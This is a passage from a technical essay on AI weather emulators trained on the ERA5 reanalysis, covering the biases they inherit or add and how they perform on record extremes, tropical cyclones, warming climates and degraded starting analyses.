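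ECMWF then used the model to reconstruct the atmosphere every six hours from 1981 to 2022, on a grid with points about 112 km apart. According to ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis*, each state draws on observations from the preceding 30 hours. Generating all 42 years took one working day. The reconstruction reproduces the main storm tracks, El Niño and La Niña, the effects of large volcanic eruptions and the long-term warming near the ground.

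ECMWF compared both AIFS-DOP and ERA5 with observations that neither had used, which is close to the test that is missing for ordinary emulators. For upper-level winds, AIFS-DOP's errors were close to ERA5's when both had the same resolution. For some surface variables, its errors were between those of ERA5 and its predecessor, ERA-Interim. AIFS-DOP therefore did not surpass ERA5, but it had less information because, unlike ERA5, it uses no observations from after the moment it describes.

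AIFS-DOP's relative humidity is too high in very dry air, including the polar regions and the stratosphere. It also has less energy than ERA5 in small-scale winds, and it represents parts of the north–south circulation less well. Its hurricanes are too weak, as expected with grid points 112 km apart.

### What changes without a reanalysis

The main gain from training on observations is that the target no longer contains the IFS's systematic errors. The model can also use data that assimilation leaves out. Boucher and colleagues report in their talk that ERA5 assimilates less than 5% of available observations. Neighbouring satellite readings largely repeat one another, but some of the unused data could be valuable.

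The talk also cites an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better models could extend useful forecasts by one to two days, and better starting states by four to five days. Emulators that start from ECMWF's analyses can gain mainly from better modeling. A model that works from observations could in principle also gain from better starting states.

But observations have errors too, and a model trained on them inherits the persistent ones. If a network of stations measures wind at 6 metres, a model trained on its readings learns the wind at 6 metres. The model may be able to separate some of these effects from the weather. For example, a satellite looks through more air at the edge of its view than in the middle, which affects its readings. GraphDOP receives the viewing angle as an input, and when the researchers set it to zero, the predictions were evidence that the network had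 learned this effect in some form. A model can't separate a fault from the weather if nothing in its inputs identifies the fault.

ERA5 also uses physics to fill gaps in the observations. A model trained without ERA5 has to learn how wind, pressure and temperature are related from the observations alone. AIFS-DOP learned many of these relationships, including how the balance between wind and pressure changes with latitude. It is weaker in very dry air, which may be because accurate humidity measurements are scarce there. Some of the missing small-scale energy is probably due to predicting the average of many possible states, since at least GraphDOP trains with squared error, which favors such averages. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* avoids part of the problem by limiting ObsCast's outputs to conditions near the ground, where stations provide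 the targets.

GraphDOP also doesn't break completely with conventional forecasting, since it uses quality-control tools that ECMWF developed for 4D-Var. Developers still have to decide which readings to trust. ERA5 went wrong at this step over Ethiopia by mishandling the timing of accurate readings. A model that treats each reading as a target for its own time should not make the same mistake.

### Fine-tuning on newer analyses

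ECMWF's operational AIFS takes a middle course by replacing ERA5 with operational analyses from 2016 to 2022 in its second training phase. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) gives two reasons for using recent years: they match today's climate, and they have more and better observations. The older data may add fairly little, since leaving out the years before 1993 hardly affected forecasts.

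How much of ERA5's bias survives this second phase should depend on how quickly the network learns the difference between the two targets. In the random-feature networks described earlier, a pattern with learning speed ψ is a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) complete after training time t. If the first target has a bias b₁ and the second has b₂, fine-tuning such a network for a time t leaves

b₂ + (b₁ − b₂) e^(−ψt).

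Suppose b₁ is 0.5 K and b₂ is 0.2 K. For a broad pattern with ψt = 3, the remaining bias is 0.21 K, so the new target has almost replaced the old one. For an irregular pattern with ψt = 0.1, the remaining bias is 0.47 K. This example shows why a short second phase might correct some errors and leave others, although AIFS is not a random-feature network.

AIFS training switches to the new target and begins using longer chains of steps in the same phase, so an improvement could come from either change. ERA5 and the operational analyses both come from versions of the IFS, so fine-tuning cannot remove the errors they share.

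Fine-tuning also has a practical drawback. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which presents a version of AIFS for forecasts several weeks ahead, notes that training on operational analyses makes the model's skill depend on the source of its starting state. The developers therefore also trained a version only on ERA5. For 2000 to 2006, they repaired this target by taking the upper levels from the corrected ERA5.1. The dependence on the starting state became visible in 2026, when an IFS upgrade changed the character of ECMWF's analyses. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that they had to try several ways of adapting AIFS's training to the new starting states.

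A reanalysis from another physics-based model would share fewer errors with ERA5. The German weather service's *AICON* (2026) trains on ICON-DREAM, a reanalysis based on the service's own forecasting system, which has grid points 13 km apart and assimilates observations every three hours. An error that appeared in ERA5-trained emulators but not in AICON would be a good candidate for one inherited from the IFS. The comparison would not prove this, because the reanalyses also differ in resolution, vertical levels and assimilation method, and AICON's developers say the effect of some of these differences on the final model is not obvious.

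Bouabid and colleagues ran a more controlled test of fine-tuning, using a climate emulator that generates daily maps of rain, temperature, humidity and wind. They first trained it on a coarse climate model that produces too little heavy rain, and the emulator reproduced that error. They then fine-tuned it on one historical run of a more detailed climate model, which they treated as the truth. Fine-tuning took 2,500 steps, compared with about 100,000 for the initial training. Afterward, the emulator's distribution of rainfall over land for 2080 to 2100 matched the detailed model's, although its training data included none of that model's future projections.

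Fine-tuning corrected the size of the increase in extreme rain more than its geographic pattern. For each degree of global warming, the heaviest daily rain of the year in the tropics increased by 3% in the coarse model, 6.6% in the detailed one and 7.7% in the fine-tuned emulator. But the pattern of where extreme rain increases most still came largely from the coarse model, because historical data cover too little warming to show that pattern clearly.

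## Tests on conditions and inputs unlike the training data

Replacing the training target exposes the errors that a student inherits. To find the errors it adds, researchers can test the student, without changing its training, on weather that its training data hardly cover. ERA5 can track an unprecedented heatwave because it assimilates measurements made during the heatwave, whereas an emulator has to predict the heatwave from what it learned from other days' weather. If ERA5 is right about the heatwave and the emulator is wrong, the emulator added the error.

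### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against ECMWF's physics-based HRES. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Over land outside Antarctica, the test year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records outnumbered cold ones almost five to one because the climate has warmed.

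Over all days of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

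Linear growth in the shortfall doesn't by itself prove that there is a cap, because choosing cases by their outcome makes even the best possible forecast look too close to normal. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed and three quarters of their variance is predictable two days ahead. On days that turn out 8 K warmer than normal, the best possible forecast averages 6 K above normal. On days that turn out 12 K warmer, it averages 9 K, so the shortfall grows from 2 K to 3 K without any failure to extrapolate. A forecast that keeps its fine detail, as HRES does, would have the same average shortfall, because its random details are unrelated to the real ones.

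HRES is therefore a useful control. It was subject to the same kind of selection, but its bias was much smaller, and its error for cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues also shifted each model's forecasts up or down by a multiple of their usual variability, which should compensate for a model that merely underpredicts extremes. HRES still identified more records for the same share of false alarms. The AI models' starting states gave them a slight advantage, because ERA5 at midnight and noon UTC uses observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for HRES.

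It is less clear that novelty made the records difficult. Google fine-tuned the operational version of GraphCast on ECMWF analyses for 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, 2020, but HRES still beat it on that year's records. Rarity may matter as much as novelty, because a few extreme cases have little influence on a loss averaged over decades of ordinary weather.

Some of the records may also be errors in ERA5. A false jump like those over Ethiopia could count as a heat record, and a correct forecast would then count as a miss. The main test avoids most of the Ethiopian cases by using only midnight and noon UTC, but Wessel and colleagues found that only about half of ERA5's heat records for 2022 also appear in ECMWF's operational analyses. Zhang and colleagues got the same ranking when they repeated their test with operational analyses as the reference, though neither those analyses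 nor ERA5 is independent of the IFS.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models still lead on records. It also found that almost all tests on records used models that give a single forecast and are trained with squared error, so the conclusion may not hold for newer, generative models. Two generative Google models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records once Wessel and colleagues had corrected for errors in the reference.

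### Forecasts that resemble an earlier climate

A warming climate gradually makes all weather less like the training data. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) compared AI forecasts of land temperature with ERA5 for the five northern winters from 2020/21 to 2024/25. The training data for both weather models centre on the late 1990s. The table gives the average difference from ERA5.

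| Model | All days, 2 days ahead | All days, 9 days ahead | Hottest 10%, 9 days ahead | Coldest 10%, 9 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet, version 2 | −0.35 K | −0.45 K | −0.91 K | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.26 K | −0.07 K | −0.34 K | +0.12 K |

Landsberg and Barnes conclude that the forecasts resemble the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, but their method probably exaggerates the lag. They looked for the five-year period in ERA5 that best matched the forecasts, and 2020 to 2025 is the last period in the record. A forecast that is too warm for today's climate can't match a later period, so errors in either direction tend to make the match earlier.

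The larger bias in the hottest forecasts has been attributed to a shortage of examples of modern heat in the training data, but smoothing could also explain it. If we subtract FourCastNet's average bias of −0.45 K, its hot extremes are about 0.46 K too cold and its cold extremes about 0.45 K too warm, as we would expect if the forecasts shrank all anomalies. The forecasts also started from an American analysis instead of ERA5, which may have contributed to the bias at two days. Pangu-Weather's average bias shrank between day 2 and day 9, although a steady pull towards the training climate should have increased it.

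A study by Rackow and colleagues, cited by Landsberg and Barnes, provides better evidence for such a pull. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AIFS were generally too warm when run in the climate of 1955, slightly too cold in that of 2023 and much too cold in a projected climate for 2049. A constant bias would have the same sign in all three climates.

The training climate can matter even when the test years fall within its range. Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2, a climate emulator trained on 1940 to 1995 and on most years from 2011 to 2022. It was 0.35 K too cold in the winters of 1996 to 2010, although its training data included both colder and warmer years and it received the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. Its bias was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most. A network trained with squared error would show this bias if its inputs did not fully distinguish a winter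 in 2005 from one in 1975, because predicting an average of the two would minimize its error.

*AIMIP Phase 1* ran eight AI models from late 1978 to 2024, supplying only sea temperatures, sea ice and sunlight. Biases relative to ERA5 were generally larger in the test period (2015 to 2024) than in the training period (1979 to 2014), and most models were too cold in the later period. Even a perfect model would be expected to show some increase, because chance variations affect a 10-year average about 1.9 times as much as a 36-year one. But chance doesn't easily explain the differences between models. NeuralGCM reproduced the recent warming well, while a newer version of ACE2 underestimated the warming even in the training period. The comparison's rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input because a network can use its steady rise to identify individual years.

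The differences became much larger when the researchers raised all sea temperatures by 2 or 4 K. There is no ground truth for this test, but physics-based models predict that the land warms more than the sea. NeuralGCM and one other model also predicted this. Three models predicted that parts of the land would cool, which is implausible. Nearly all the models had smaller biases in the historical climate than the conventional climate model used for comparison, so a close fit to ERA5 did not guarantee plausible predictions for a warmer world.

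### Weak storms in ERA5 and weaker storms in its students

When ERA5 is the reference, all of these tests measure added error but not inherited error. Both can be measured for tropical cyclones, because meteorological agencies publish separate estimates of each storm's position and strength, known as best-track data. Suppose the best track gives a storm's strongest wind as 60 m/s, ERA5 gives 40 m/s and an emulator predicts 35 m/s. The emulator's wind is 5 m/s too weak compared with ERA5 and 25 m/s too weak compared with the best track, and 20 m/s of that larger error is inherited from ERA5.

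*Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) points out that best-track winds are estimates for a point, so part of those 20 m/s would be representativeness error rather than inherited error.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested generative models on 178 cyclones. It averaged the strongest wind near the storm in each forecast, so differences in storm position did not blur the peaks. GenCast, trained only on ERA5, underestimated ERA5's already weak winds for roughly the first six days. FourCastNet 3 had a smaller bias over the same period. This error is in addition to ERA5's own, and its size depends on the model.

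For 2025, Chalumeau and colleagues tested the two Google models from the study by Wessel and colleagues, the operational version of GenCast and WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN). Both had trained on ERA5 before fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger cyclones. Both still predicted weaker winds than those analyses, and their storms were closer in strength to ERA5's. This error may come from ERA5 and have survived fine-tuning. But Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance does not prove this, and a model that weakened the operational storms for other reasons could produce similar winds. They did not compare forecasts of the same storms from the same model with and without fine-tuning.

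FGN still forecast storm tracks well despite the weak storms. For about 90% of the 41 storms in this comparison, it gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. The relationship between wind and pressure was also realistic, with a rank correlation of −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in the operational analyses.

AIFS greatly underestimates storms' maximum winds, but most of the error can be corrected. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) found that AIFS's maximum winds in 2025 were on average 28.8 knots (about 15 m/s) below the best track. The average absolute error was 28.9 knots, so almost every forecast was too weak. A correction trained on best-track data for 2016 to 2024 reduced the bias to 1.9 knots and the average absolute error to 10.8 knots. The correction also uses recent estimates of the storm's actual strength, so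 some of the improvement comes from information that AIFS lacks.

For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, the corrected forecasts were still 19.5 knots too weak on average. Official American forecasts, which people prepare using several models, were 19.7 knots too weak, so the remaining error is not unique to models trained on ERA5.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

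In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet to separate the effect of missing examples from other weaknesses of the model, which most studies of extremes cannot do. They removed every state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, roughly the strength of a Category 3 storm in ERA5. This took out a quarter of the training data. For a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained five networks on each dataset and tested them on the 20 storms between 2018 and 2023 that fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, their threshold for Category 5.

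The control networks predicted these storms about as well as networks trained on the full data, although both somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. In forecasts from the networks that had never trained on strong storms, pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When these networks started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet their storm tracks and global weather scores were about as good as those of the other networks, so standard scores would not have revealed the problem.

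This is strong evidence of added error, since ERA5 contained the storms and the control rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. But the test is severe, and FourCastNet is an early emulator. Sun and colleagues expect similar results from newer models, because those models learn in the same basic way, but did not retrain any.

The reduced dataset still contained many mid-latitude storms below 988 hPa, but these did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 test storms they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset.

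An emulator would need this ability to improve on ERA5 in places with few observations. The experiment shows that some transfer between regions is possible, but it used ERA5 as the reference, so it could not show whether the result was closer to the truth than ERA5.

### The 2024 Dubai rainfall

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined AI forecasts of this storm, which was about twice as strong as anything in the region's training data. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and AIFS predicted the rainfall up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute the models' success to "translocation", meaning that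 they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

This is hard to reconcile with the results on temperature records, which are also local. A temperature that breaks a record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain, so translocation should have helped with temperature too. Perhaps rainstorms depend mostly on large-scale air movement, which works alike in many places, while temperature near the ground depends more on local soil, snow and terrain. Or the Dubai forecast may have been lucky. A single event chosen because it was extreme is weak evidence of how often such forecasts succeed or give false alarms.

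AI models had mixed results in other cases in the review by Messori and colleagues. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models predicted too gradual a drop in temperature. For the record rainfall in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast predicted the rain's location better than HRES but underestimated the total by more than HRES did.

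AIFS's tropical cyclones also lag less than those in the IFS, and the explanation for the front may be the same. The models learned from analyses in which observations had corrected the positions of these weather systems.

### Withholding observations from the starting state

AIFS still starts every forecast from an analysis made with the IFS. In a technical memorandum, Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF (2026) tested the effect of a worse analysis. They repeated the assimilation for the summer of 2022 and the following winter, each time leaving out one group of observations: all conventional measurements (from stations, balloons, aircraft and similar sources), satellite microwave, satellite infrared, or satellite radio occultation. They then ran the IFS and AIFS from the same analyses, without retraining AIFS, and scored both against ECMWF's operational analyses from the second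 day onwards.

Both systems' forecasts got worse, and AIFS's usually worsened more. For tropical winds at about 12 km, five days ahead, leaving out conventional, microwave or infrared data raised AIFS's error by at least twice as large a percentage as the IFS's. The exception was radio occultation data, whose removal affected the two about equally in the lower atmosphere. Even the most damaging removals reduced AIFS's forecast skill at day 5 by only about six hours. With all observations, it led the IFS by about half a day in the northern extratropics, one day in the southern extratropics and a day and a half in the tropics.

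Bormann and colleagues give two explanations for the larger loss. The first is that AIFS adds less error of its own during the forecast, so the same increase in starting error raises its total error by a larger percentage. Suppose starting errors contribute 4 to the squared error of both systems, and the forecast model contributes 5 in the IFS and 2 in AIFS. If missing observations raise the starting contribution to 5 in both, the IFS's total error rises from √9 to √10, or 5%, and AIFS's from √6 to √7, or 8%.

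By this reasoning, because AIFS errors are typically 10 to 25% lower, its percentage loss would be about 1.2 to 1.8 times the IFS's. That explains much of the difference, but probably not a doubling.

The second explanation is that the altered analyses no longer resemble the ones AIFS trained on. Leaving out conventional data changed the average analysis most, making parts of the lower tropical atmosphere more than 0.4 K cooler, and also caused the largest and most consistent extra loss in AIFS. The seasonal results are evidence against this explanation, because the analyses changed in both seasons but AIFS's extra loss was larger from June to August. Fine-tuning AIFS on the altered analyses would show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar inputs, but the study did not include this test.

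The 2026 IFS upgrade is clearer evidence that unfamiliar inputs matter. AIFS has overtaken the IFS as a forecast model but still starts every forecast from an IFS analysis. The upgrade made these analyses more accurate, but AIFS initially made significantly worse forecasts from them, and ECMWF had to adapt the model. A student can therefore come to rely on the characteristics of its teacher's analyses, including their errors, and lose skill when the teacher improves.

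Training without a reanalysis does not remove this sensitivity. When ECMWF withheld observations from a very early version of its model that learns directly from instrument data, the model lost up to a hundred times as much skill as the IFS did. Bormann and colleagues expect that training with some observations missing would help, but nobody has yet confirmed this.

The same experiments could also help test whether a student surpasses its teacher. In the run without conventional data, the analysis is independent of weather balloon measurements. Researchers could therefore use those measurements to check both the analysis and a six-hour AIFS forecast started from the previous analysis. AIFS's training targets used earlier balloon data, so a fault common to all balloons could still favour AIFS. But the comparison would not require a new reanalysis or retraining.
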